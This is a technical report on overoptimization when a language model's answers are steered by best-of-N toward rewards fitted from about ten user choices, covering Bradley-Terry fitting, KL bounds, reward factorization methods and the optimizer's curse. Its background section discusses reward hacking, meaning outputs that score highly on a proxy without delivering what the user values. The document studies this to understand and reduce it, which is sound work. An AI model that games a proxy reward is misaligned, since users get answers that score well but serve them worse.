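# Overoptimization when steering AI outputs toward rewards estimated from a few user choices

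## Background: learning one person's reward and searching for outputs that score highly

Overoptimization happens when searching harder for high-scoring outputs makes those outputs worse, because the score is only an estimate of what someone wants. It occurs in many branches of machine learning, including when a system adapts a language model's answers to one person. The system asks the person to pick the better answer in each of a few pairs, estimates from these choices what the person likes, and then steers the model toward answers that score highly on the estimate.

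Suppose a new user of a writing assistant sees ten prompts, each with two answers, and clicks the answer she prefers in each pair. From these ten choices, the system fits a reward function, which assigns a number to any answer. When she types her next prompt, the language model writes 64 candidate answers, and the system shows her only the one with the highest fitted reward. If she happened to pick the shorter answer in eight of the ten pairs, the fitted reward function may favor answers simply for being short. The highest-scoring of the 64 candidates may then be too short to be useful, even though the highest-scoring of four would have suited her well.

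Existing methods come close to this case. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers a user's reward from about ten choices and, in some experiments, picks the best of several sampled answers. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that used 10 and 25 comparisons to work out how to blend specialized models for one user.

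### From ten choices to a reward

Each click gives a comparison, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt the user chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), includes a real example in which someone asked several models who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change and that the reader should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but this comparison alone does not show whether the reason was the correct name, the fuller reply or the note of caution.

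The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(user chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, the user chooses each with probability 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by one unit, she chooses it with probability 73%, and if it is higher by three units, 95%. Under this model, she may therefore sometimes click the answer she values less, most often when the two rewards are close. To fit a reward, the system looks for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their log probabilities.

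The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot infer the absolute level of a reward from choices. This doesn't matter for ranking candidates for one prompt. A more serious problem is that a vast number of reward functions fit the same ten comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce that number by building each user's reward from base reward functions, which are scoring functions that the system learns from many users and shares among all of them.

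The fitted function is the proxy reward. The true reward is how much the user values an answer, and nobody can observe it directly, so every experiment needs a substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, both to label the comparisons used to train smaller proxies and to provide scores in place of the true reward. Other researchers ask human judges, or measure how closely an output resembles something the user wrote.

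The proxy gap is the selected answer's proxy reward minus its true reward. Choices don't determine an absolute level of reward, so the gap is meaningful only when both rewards share a zero point and a scale. Gao and colleagues set the average reward of the original model's outputs to zero for every reward model, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's degree of confidence. They interpreted the remaining gap as the amount by which actual reward fell short of predicted reward.

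### Best-of-N and the distance from the original model

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate outputs from the language model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This report uses best-of-64 as its running example. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but the user sees answers that the proxy ranks highly far more often than the model would produce them on its own.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the size of this change. For each answer that the steered system returns, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the steered system and its probability under the original model, then average over the returned answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N the standard expression is

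KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking the answers. Let each possible answer have rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. A single sample's rank is uniformly distributed, so its density is 1. The rank of the best of N samples has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. Dividing the second density by the first and taking the logarithm gives log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best of N samples, log u averages −1/N, so this averages log N − (N − 1)/N.

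For N = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, for N = 64 it gives 3.17, and for N = 1,000 it gives 5.91. At 3.17 nats, the returned answer is, in geometric average, about 24 times as likely under best-of-64 as under the original model. Each further doubling of N doubles the computation and adds about 0.7 nats. The formula doesn't depend on the reward, so a good proxy and a worthless one produce the same divergence at the same N. The divergence measures how hard the system searched, but not whether the search moved toward answers the user likes.

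Researchers long treated the expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The most the system can do, with any number of samples, is return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the expression grows without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of generators.

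The error is small when the model rarely produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. If no output is more likely than one in a million, this bound is less than 0.01 nats at N = 64 but about 2 nats at N = 1,000. The formula is therefore a good estimate for paragraphs of free text at moderate N, but a poor one for a yes-or-no question.

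### What happens to the true reward as the search grows

As N rises, the winner's proxy reward rises too, because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be larger. The true reward may follow any of several patterns. The figures below are invented for illustration, with the average reward of the original model's answers set to zero.

| As N goes from 4 to 64 | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy gap |
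|---|---|---|---|
| True reward rises while the gap widens | 1.0 → 2.3 | 0.6 → 1.1 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| True reward levels off | 1.0 → 2.3 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 1.7 |
| True reward falls | 1.0 → 2.3 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 2.0 |

Only the last row is overoptimization in the strict sense. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define it as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. In the first row, the proxy overestimates the user's reward, but she still gains from the longer search. In the second, the extra 60 candidates waste computation. An operator who sees only the proxy scores cannot tell which row applies, since the proxy column is the same in all three. A single system can also move from one row to the next. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which used proxies trained on large pooled datasets,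 the gold reward rose and then fell.

Two older terms describe the same problem. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Aouad and colleagues describe overoptimization as an extreme form of it. Reward hacking is the usual name for behavior that earns a high score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. Many writers use it interchangeably with overoptimization, though reward hacking emphasizes the exploit and overoptimization emphasizes the measured fall in true reward.

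*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how much depends on the quality of the proxy in personalized writing. The experiment drew up to 64 candidates per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model on nine datasets. The true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, between the candidate and a text the user had actually written. When the candidate with the highest true reward was selected, the score kept rising up to N = 64 candidates on every type of task. Selecting this way guarantees that the score cannot fall as candidates are added, but the steady rise shows that larger pools contained better-matched answers.

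Four general-purpose reward models then selected outputs from the same pools. All four had been trained on large pooled datasets, one with 2.4 million preference samples. None was fitted to the individual user, although each had the user's profile in its prompt. On short texts, the best of the four stopped improving by N = 16. On long question answering, it never beat the score of a single unselected sample. At N = 64 it captured at most 23% of the available gain, so the pools contained better outputs that the reward models failed to select. These results don't show how a reward fitted to ten of the user's own choices would have performed, because its errors would come from scarce data about that user rather than from training on plentiful data about other people.

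Testing a proxy by optimizing it is older than personalization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on pooled human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They compared these models with ROUGE, here the overlap with a reference summary, by checking how often each measure agreed with human labelers and by running best-of-N on each. For best-of-N, they sampled N summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, kept the one that the measure ranked highest, and had people judge the selected summaries, with N as high as 2,048, or about 6.6 nats. Best-of-N depends only on how a measure ranks the candidates, so it can be used to compare measures on different scales. Human preference peaked at a smaller N when ROUGE selected the summaries than when the reward models did, and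 the peak was substantially lower.

The worst failure in the same work, where proxy scores ended up anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences, came from reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, not from best-of-N. ROUGE's poor performance is also a reason to treat the figures of Ma and colleagues with some care. Word overlap is a more plausible sign of personal style than it was of summary quality, because their reference text is the user's own, but they have not yet checked it against human judgments.

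### Why personalization happens at inference time, and on how little data

A single reward for everybody does not solve the user's problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A reward trained on both users' choices scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

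The obvious alternative is to train a separate model for each user. Shenfeld and colleagues consider this infeasible in most cases because it typically requires thousands of data points per person, plus the cost of training and maintaining all the models. In an older study, Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune one 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Even a hundredfold saving would leave about three GPU-days per user. Cheaper kinds of per-user training exist, such as small add-on modules for a shared model, so cost and data requirements do not rule the approach out.

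Steering at inference time uses one language model for everyone and stores only a small reward function for each user. This takes less compute per user but more per answer. Best-of-64 sampling generates 64 complete responses to every prompt, and Ma and colleagues found that scoring a pool of responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much compute as generating it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much data one person supplies. It describes PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Each person held 5.7 conversations on average, a figure that Lee and colleagues cite as evidence that such data is scarce. But each conversation yields several judgments. Participants used a slider to rate up to four competing answers at the first turn and two at every later turn, or about 49 answers per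 person. These ratings can be turned into at most about 48 comparisons per person, many of which overlap because they reuse the same four answers. The participants were paid volunteers who spent 70 minutes on the task. A customer setting up a writing assistant will probably stop much sooner, and ten choices is a fair guess at how many she will tolerate.

Pooled reward models learn from thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons; Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 synthetic ones. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size, although they caution that the lack of any advantage for larger models may be specific to their setup. To fit a usable reward to ten choices, 200 times fewer, a system must start with a good deal of information about how people's preferences vary.

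## Estimating a user's reward from a few comparisons

### How much ten choices can reveal

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats N binary choices as an N-bit description of the user, which can distinguish at most 2^N reward functions, or 1,024 for ten choices.

Real choices convey less than that. Suppose a user values one of two answers one unit of reward more than the other, and the system assigns each answer a 50% chance of being the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she clicks the better answer 73% of the time, so her click conveys only 0.16 bits. If the rewards differ by three units, it conveys 0.72 bits. A click that the system could have predicted conveys almost no information.

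Ten bits of information about a user are far too few to train a separate reward model for that user. Shenfeld and colleagues tried this approach on simulated users, starting from a language model with 500 million parameters, and needed more than 500 comparisons per user to reach full performance. With 5 to 40 comparisons, training only a final layer on top of the unchanged language model worked best, but the per-user models still did poorly.

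Ten bits can still be enough to pick one of 1,024 good candidates. The methods below get their candidates from other people's choices and use the new user's clicks only to choose among them.

### Reward factorization

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, for Personalization via Reward Factorization. In PReF, the reward of user i for an answer y to a prompt x is a weighted sum:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1·φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ·φ_J(x, y)

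The φs are the shared base reward functions. The λs are the user weights, which measure how much user i cares about each base function and in which direction. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight base functions in one set of experiments and six in another, so the new user's ten choices must determine six or eight numbers.

To learn the base functions, the system needs choices from many users, several of whom have judged the same pairs of answers. It arranges these choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition approximates this table by the product of two much thinner ones, which provide a first guess at J numbers for each user and J for each pair. A neural network then learns to predict a pair's numbers from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Finally, the system adjusts the network and all the users' weights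 together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This last step has many local optima, and the results varied much more between training runs without the first guess.

The factorization is not unique. Doubling every base function and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, as does any invertible linear mixing of the base functions if the weights are transformed to compensate. So a single base function may not match any trait a person would name. The learned scores still had some recognizable structure. When GPT-4 described the main axes along which they varied, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

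For a new user the base functions stay fixed. Let d_s be the list of J base scores of the answer she chose in comparison s, minus the scores of the answer she rejected. The system looks for the weights λ that maximize

Σ_s log σ(λ·d_s) − (β/2)‖λ‖²

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The sum is the log probability of her recorded choices, and the last term is a penalty on large weights, with strength β. This is ordinary regularized logistic regression, and unlike the joint training it has a single maximum. PReF also selects the pairs that it shows her, instead of drawing them at random.

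Shenfeld and colleagues first measured how quickly PReF learns on a dataset they call Attributes. GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length, formality and humor, and judged 100 pairs as each user. A language model in the role of the user then compared the steered answers with the original model's. The steered answers won 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so most of the benefit came early. However, these users are easy to tell apart, since seven noise-free choices can distinguish 128 users and the dataset has only 84.

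A second set of experiments used the PRISM conversations. PReF won 76.7% of comparisons after five choices and 80.2% after ten, while answers produced from the instructions participants had written for themselves won 61.9%. GPT-4o made these choices, not the participants, because different people had seen different conversations in the original data. Shenfeld and colleagues had it play the participants, using their profiles, and label about 110,000 comparisons.

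The strongest evidence comes from 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system estimated the user weights from the first 15 choices and used the other 15 as a test. Each test prompt paired GPT-4o's default answer with a revision of it that the system had picked from a large pool for its estimated reward. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The base functions came from the simulated users of Attributes, so they carry over to real people at least in part.

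Volunteers differed around this average, with some preferring the personalized answer almost every time and others close to indifferent. The study did not test randomly chosen revisions, so some of the advantage may come from the extra round of revision rather than the estimated weights.

### Why consistent choices do not determine the size of the weights

With only ten choices, the estimate depends on the penalty in the formula above. A user's choices are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every chosen answer a higher reward than the answer she rejected. When they are, doubling those weights doubles every reward difference and moves the predicted probability of each recorded choice closer to 1. Each further doubling improves the fit again, so without a penalty, maximum likelihood sends the weights to infinity and the fitted model predicts every one of her choices with certainty.

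Suppose the only base function measures brevity, and a user compares ten pairs of answers in which one answer is exactly one unit briefer than the other. If she picks the shorter answer all ten times, the best weight without a penalty is infinite. With β = 0.02, the penalty strength that Shenfeld and colleagues used in training, the best weight is 4.7, and the predicted probability that she will pick the shorter answer next time is 99%. With β = 1, the best weight is 1.6 and the probability is 84%. Her choices give no reason to prefer either prediction.

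If she picks the shorter answer only eight times out of ten, the two exceptions limit the weight. Without a penalty, the best value is log(8/2), or 1.39, and a penalty of 0.02 barely changes it. With several base functions, however, the choices may be separable again. For example, if the two longer answers she picked were also more formal, a positive weight on formality could account for them.

This happens often. When the pairs have no special alignment, Cover's theorem (1965) counts the answer patterns that some set of weights can reproduce exactly. The table applies it to a user who answers by flipping a coin.

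| Comparisons | Separable with 6 base functions | Separable with 8 base functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 98% |
| 15 | 21% | 60% |
| 20 | 3% | 18% |

So with ten comparisons and eight base functions, some set of weights nearly always fits even meaningless answers perfectly. If a user's reward really is a weighted sum of the base functions, and she always clicks the answer she values more, her choices are separable no matter how many questions she answers.

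Separable choices determine a rough direction, meaning the relative sizes and signs of the weights. Each comparison rules out half of all directions. Ten comparisons with eight base functions divide the directions into 1,004 regions, and the user's choices identify one of them. An average region holds 0.1% of all directions, but in eight dimensions a round cone of that size still extends about 29 degrees from its axis. Twenty comparisons reduce this to about 13 degrees.

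The penalty determines which weights within the region are chosen. It mainly affects their size, but it also changes their direction somewhat. A weak penalty favors the direction that maximizes the smallest margin across the comparisons, and a strong one favors the direction of the sum of the score differences d_s.

The overall size of the proxy reward affects reward-guided decoding, which adds the reward to the model's own token scores. It also matters when an operator reads a reward difference as a degree of confidence. It doesn't affect best-of-64, which uses only the ranking.

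### Other ways to share structure between users

Several other methods learn from many users, then use a few choices from a new user to place that user among them. They differ in their assumptions about how people vary.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum as PReF but requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. This keeps the weights bounded, so fitting a new user needs no penalty. But a user who dislikes a quality can get a suitable reward only if some base function scores the opposite quality. The base functions also set the scale of rewards for everyone, so the model has little room to represent one user being more decisive than another with the same tastes. Fitting to a single comparison puts all the weight on whichever base function most favors the chosen answer over the rejected one.

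*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for pluralistic alignment, instead represents each user by an ideal point in a space of possible answers. An answer's reward falls with its squared distance from that point, so more of a quality is better only until it reaches the user's ideal. This suits preferences such as medium length. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, so a new user again needs only K weights.

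Chen and colleagues also bound how much worse the resulting predictions are, on average, than the best predictions that any prototypes of this kind allow. For a simple linear version, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the dimension of the answer space, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons per user. The shared part falls as more people contribute data. The personal part depends only on the user's own choices, and halving it takes four times as many. The bound is useful for this scaling and not for its absolute value: with K = 8 and m = 10 the personal part is 0.9, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

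On one summarization dataset, PAL predicted 92% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each user. That dataset contains only two kinds of user, a majority who prefer longer summaries and a minority who prefer shorter ones, so one reliable choice would be enough to tell which kind a user is.

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a neural network reads the user's choices and outputs a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarizes her. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. VPL fits nothing to the new user, so it depends on the network having seen similar sets of choices in training. On Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL matched PReF after five choices, with a win rate of 78%, but stayed at 80% after both ten and twenty. Bose and colleagues noticed that its summary of a user hardly changed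 as more examples came in. (Lee and colleagues, in their Variational Reward Factorization, instead estimate a probability distribution over the user weights.)

Meta-learning trains a system to adapt quickly by having it practice on many users with a few choices each. Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weighted sum of base functions but also learns the weights from which every new user starts. The system then moves these weights one or a few small steps toward those that fit the user's choices. Stopping after a few steps acts like a penalty because it keeps the weights from growing large. The method assumes that most users' weights are close to the starting weights.

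FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) has no explicit user weights. Singh and colleagues instead put the user's past choices into a language model's prompt and fine-tune the model to predict the next one. They trained it on more than a million synthetic preferences, and found that the simulated users had to be both varied and self-consistent for the skill to transfer to real people. When a simulated user's description left a choice open, another model made the choice and added the reason to the description. In a test with 50 real people and 11 questions, FSPO's answers beat the unmodified model's 68% of the time, and beat those of a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data without personalization 72% of the time. The second comparison is better evidence that personalization helps, because both models were fine-tuned.

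The last method describes a user's preferences in words instead of weights. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads roughly three of the user's past choices, then writes a description of her and a scoring scheme, such as 30 points for helpfulness and 20 for accuracy. The scheme can change with each prompt, so it can reward brevity when she is driving and detail when she is at her desk. On a dataset of real choices by 131 people, the method's accuracy rose from 60% with one past choice to 65% with two and 73% with three, but a fourth did not improve it further.

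P-GenRM can also generate several schemes for one user, average their scores, and add the average score under similar users' schemes. With 16 schemes for the user, adding 8 similar users raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.9%, but adding 16 similar users lowered it to 72.6%. Using 8 similar users and none of the user's own schemes gave 66.9%. Other people's tastes help fill gaps in what the system knows about a user, but they are a poor replacement for the user's own choices.

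Research groups disagree about whether such methods help at all on the real choices of PRISM participants. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 643 new users with an average of 3.9 comparisons each, and reported a large advantage. Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same filtering rule and almost the same number of users. The table gives the percentage of new users' held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

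| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 61.0 | 64.2 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9 |

Both groups averaged over 20 random splits, and results varied by about one percentage point between splits, so chance does not explain LoRe's drop from 71.0 to 63.1. Each group found its own method best. In the second column, no personalized method beats the shared reward by even one point. On a filtered version of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues also found that VPL and PAL scored at least five points below a shared reward model, although P-GenRM scored two points above it. The large gains reported for PReF come from simulated users and a small group of volunteers. With about four real choices per person, it is safer to expect a gain of one or two points over a shared reward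 than a gain of ten.

### Three sources of error

An estimated reward can be wrong because the user made too few choices, because some of her choices were noisy, or because she cares about something that no base function measures. To separate these, let λ* be the weights that come closest to what the user wants, and let m(x, y) be the part of her true reward that the base functions miss. If λ̂ stands for the estimated weights, then

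estimated reward − true reward = (λ̂ − λ*)·φ(x, y) − m(x, y)

The number of choices and the noise in them both affect the first term. Even if the user never misclicks, ten comparisons leave a wide range of directions open, as the 29-degree cone shows. Noise adds the risk that the true direction lies outside the range her choices seem to allow. On average, one choice in twenty is misleading if she picks the better answer 95% of the time, and nearly three in ten are if she picks it 73% of the time.

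Asking the user the same question again reveals whether a click was a slip, but gives no information about qualities on which the two answers agree. New questions help with both problems, and enough of them shrink the first term toward zero.

The term m(x, y) does not shrink as the user makes more choices. If she wants answers to name their sources and no base function responds to sources, the system will not learn to look for them even after a thousand choices. Worse, the missing quality can distort the other weights. Suppose she picks shorter answers because in this set they happen to contain fewer mistakes. If no base function measures mistakes, the estimate will give weight to brevity instead, and further choices from similar pairs will only reduce the uncertainty about that weight.

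Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for PAL, which cannot generalize to users whose ideal points lie outside the range that the prototypes span. Their bound does not capture the problem because it compares PAL with the best estimate possible with prototypes, not with the user's true reward. In the test with volunteers, the base functions came from seven attributes. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that none of these offered a way to improve on GPT-4o for the nearly indifferent participants.

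Adding base functions reduces what the system misses but leaves more weights to estimate from the same ten choices. With 40 choices per simulated user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond six base functions. Cai and colleagues, who had only a few real choices per user, saw no noticeable gain beyond two.

A method can have good average accuracy and still fail for some users. Meta Reward Modeling was 38% accurate for the 10% of new PRISM users it predicted worst, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the other methods did worse. Unusual tastes may explain part of this, but these users had only about three test conversations each. With so few, accuracy will be very low for some users by chance alone, and the lowest 10% will tend to include them.

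### When other people's choices can reveal the base functions

All of this assumes that the base functions are right. Whether a system can learn them depends on who supplied the training choices, because a user's choices reflect the base functions only through her own weights. If nobody in the training population cares about humor, no choice in the data depends on it, and the system's humor score can be arbitrarily wrong with no sign of the error in the data.

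Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turned this intuition into a theorem. The training users' weights must span every direction in which an error in the base functions could change which answer is best for some user. A simpler sufficient condition is that the average of λλᵀ over the users has full rank, which means that no combination of base functions is irrelevant to all of them. This requires at least as many users as base functions, and even a thousand users with the same tastes would not satisfy it.

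Kang measures success by regret, the reward lost by returning an answer other than the user's best, added up over all rounds. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly refits the model and acts on the current estimate keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds it runs. If the condition fails, the total regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

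The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The true rewards must fit the factorized form exactly, so the model can't be missing any quality that users care about. Each user's best answer must also beat the next best by some minimum margin on almost every prompt, which is doubtful when choosing among 64 similar candidates for a paragraph. The result also covers only a fixed set of users who all keep supplying choices. In Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten base functions, the regret leveled off within the first 200,000 rounds, or about 20,000 choices per user. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which the shared part of the model can be learned, but not how accurately a new user's reward can be estimated from ten choices.

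Existing datasets may not meet the diversity condition. Chen and colleagues point out that many come from labelers who followed strict rubrics, so the choices reflect the rubric more than the labelers' own tastes. On a large collection of image preferences, PAL matched or beat earlier reward models even with a single prototype, which treats all users as having the same preferences. Simulated users avoid this uniformity, but they differ only in the attributes their designers included.

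## Why selecting the top-scoring output magnifies estimation errors

A reward fitted to ten choices is wrong about nearly every answer, too high for some and too low for others. If the system showed the user one candidate at random, these errors would roughly cancel on average. But best-of-64 picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward. A candidate can win because the user would like it or because its estimated reward is too high, and it usually wins partly for both reasons.

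### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Smith and Winkler consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would equal the option's true value on average if the analysis were repeated many times. But the chosen option's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate.

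In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation for 64 options gives 2.34.

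The general proof takes one line. Write V for an estimate and v for a true value, let "top" be the option with the highest estimate, and let "best" be the option with the highest true value. Then

V_top − v_top ≥ V_top − v_best ≥ V_best − v_best

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate exceeds the top one. The last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is best does not depend on them. The first difference, which is the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

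Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the 0.22 in the original paper, which they traced to an error in their simulation.) If the values are three units apart, the average disappointment is 0.07. Many of the 64 candidates for one prompt will be about equally good, which is close to the worst case.

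Selection magnifies errors less when the options share them. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the selected option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time, and the selected option is, on average, as good as estimated.

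A fitted reward's errors are partly shared across candidates because they come from the same wrong weights. If the weight on brevity is too high by 0.5, each candidate's score is off by 0.5 times its brevity, so the error can change which one wins only if the candidates differ in brevity. But the same weight applies to later prompts, so this user will keep getting answers that are too short.

### What Bayes' rule corrects

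Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value rather than as the value itself. The decision maker starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over true values before seeing any estimates. She uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate, then ranks the options by the means of the resulting posterior distributions. If true values vary around zero with variance τ² and the estimate's error has variance σ², the posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). When the two variances are equal, the posterior mean is half the estimate.

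If the prior and the error model are correct, selection by posterior mean causes no disappointment on average. The posterior mean is the average true value given everything the decision maker has seen, and it remains so for the option she chooses because her choice depends only on what she has seen. An unbiased estimate has a weaker guarantee because it is right on average for a given true value, but when she chooses, she knows the estimate and not the true value.

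The same argument covers longer searches. When the proxy is the correct posterior mean, the winner's average true reward equals the average of the highest posterior mean among the N candidates, and adding a candidate can't lower that maximum. Scarce data make the posterior means less spread out, so the gain rises more slowly or levels off. Aouad and colleagues prove that a limited number of comparisons caps the gain in a model where each answer's reward is independent of the others. But scarce data alone don't make the average true reward fall. It falls only if the proxy ranks some answers wrongly given the evidence, either because its form is wrong or because it is more confident about some answers than the evidence warrants.

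Bayes' rule can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. If all are equally reliable, it shrinks them by the same factor and their order stays the same. In an example that a reader posted under the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one of ten boxes holds 50 gold coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value picks that box and gets 45 coins, while someone who discounts the unreliable labels picks the box with 50.

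The obvious difficulty with the Bayesian remedy is choosing the prior. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions). This is easier in personalization than in most applications because the system can look at how weights vary among earlier users, though the resulting prior will be wrong for a new user whose tastes are unlike theirs. The penalty in the logistic fit already acts as a prior: a penalty of strength β amounts to assuming that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/β. The value of 0.02 that Shenfeld and colleagues used in training implies a standard deviation of about 7. If real users' weights vary much less than that, the fitted reward will be overconfident.

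### Ten choices in 5 dimensions and in 64

An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Each answer has d features, which vary among the model's answers as independent standard normal variables. The user's true reward is w·x, where x is the list of features and w is a list of weights with length one. The user compares m random pairs of answers and always picks the one with the higher true reward. For each pair, the system subtracts the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one, and it adds up these differences to estimate the direction of w. This method is cruder than the logistic regression on feature differences that Liu and colleagues describe, but easier to analyze.

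The quality of the estimate depends on the cosine of the angle between it and w, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. Rescale the feature differences so that each has a variance of one. Along w, every difference is positive, because she never errs, and the average is √(2/π), or 0.80. After m choices the sum along w is about 0.80m. In each of the other d − 1 directions the differences are as likely to be negative as positive, so they add up to a random total with variance m. Together these totals have a length of about √(m(d − 1)). The cosine is therefore about

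1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2m))

With ten choices, the cosine is 0.78 for 5 features and 0.30 for 64. It would be 0.04 for the 4,096 features that Liu and colleagues list for the internal representation of LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized language model. This is one reason to compress the features into a few base reward functions first.

On average, the winner of best-of-N differs from a typical output only along the estimated direction. Its average position along that direction is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, and the true gain is that maximum times the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. In the table, zero is the average reward of the original model's answers. The last two columns are for a variant discussed below.

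| N | Expected maximum | True gain, 5 features | True gain, 64 features | 5 features, user dislikes extremes | 64 features, user dislikes extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.84 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.54 | 0.98 | 1.10 | −0.46 |

In the third and fourth columns, the gain never falls, however poor the estimate, but the predicted reward is too high. If the system treats the estimated direction as the user's actual weights, it predicts a reward equal to the expected maximum. With 64 features and 64 candidates, it predicts 2.34, but the actual gain is 0.71. Multiplying the proxy by the cosine would correct the prediction without changing which candidate is selected.

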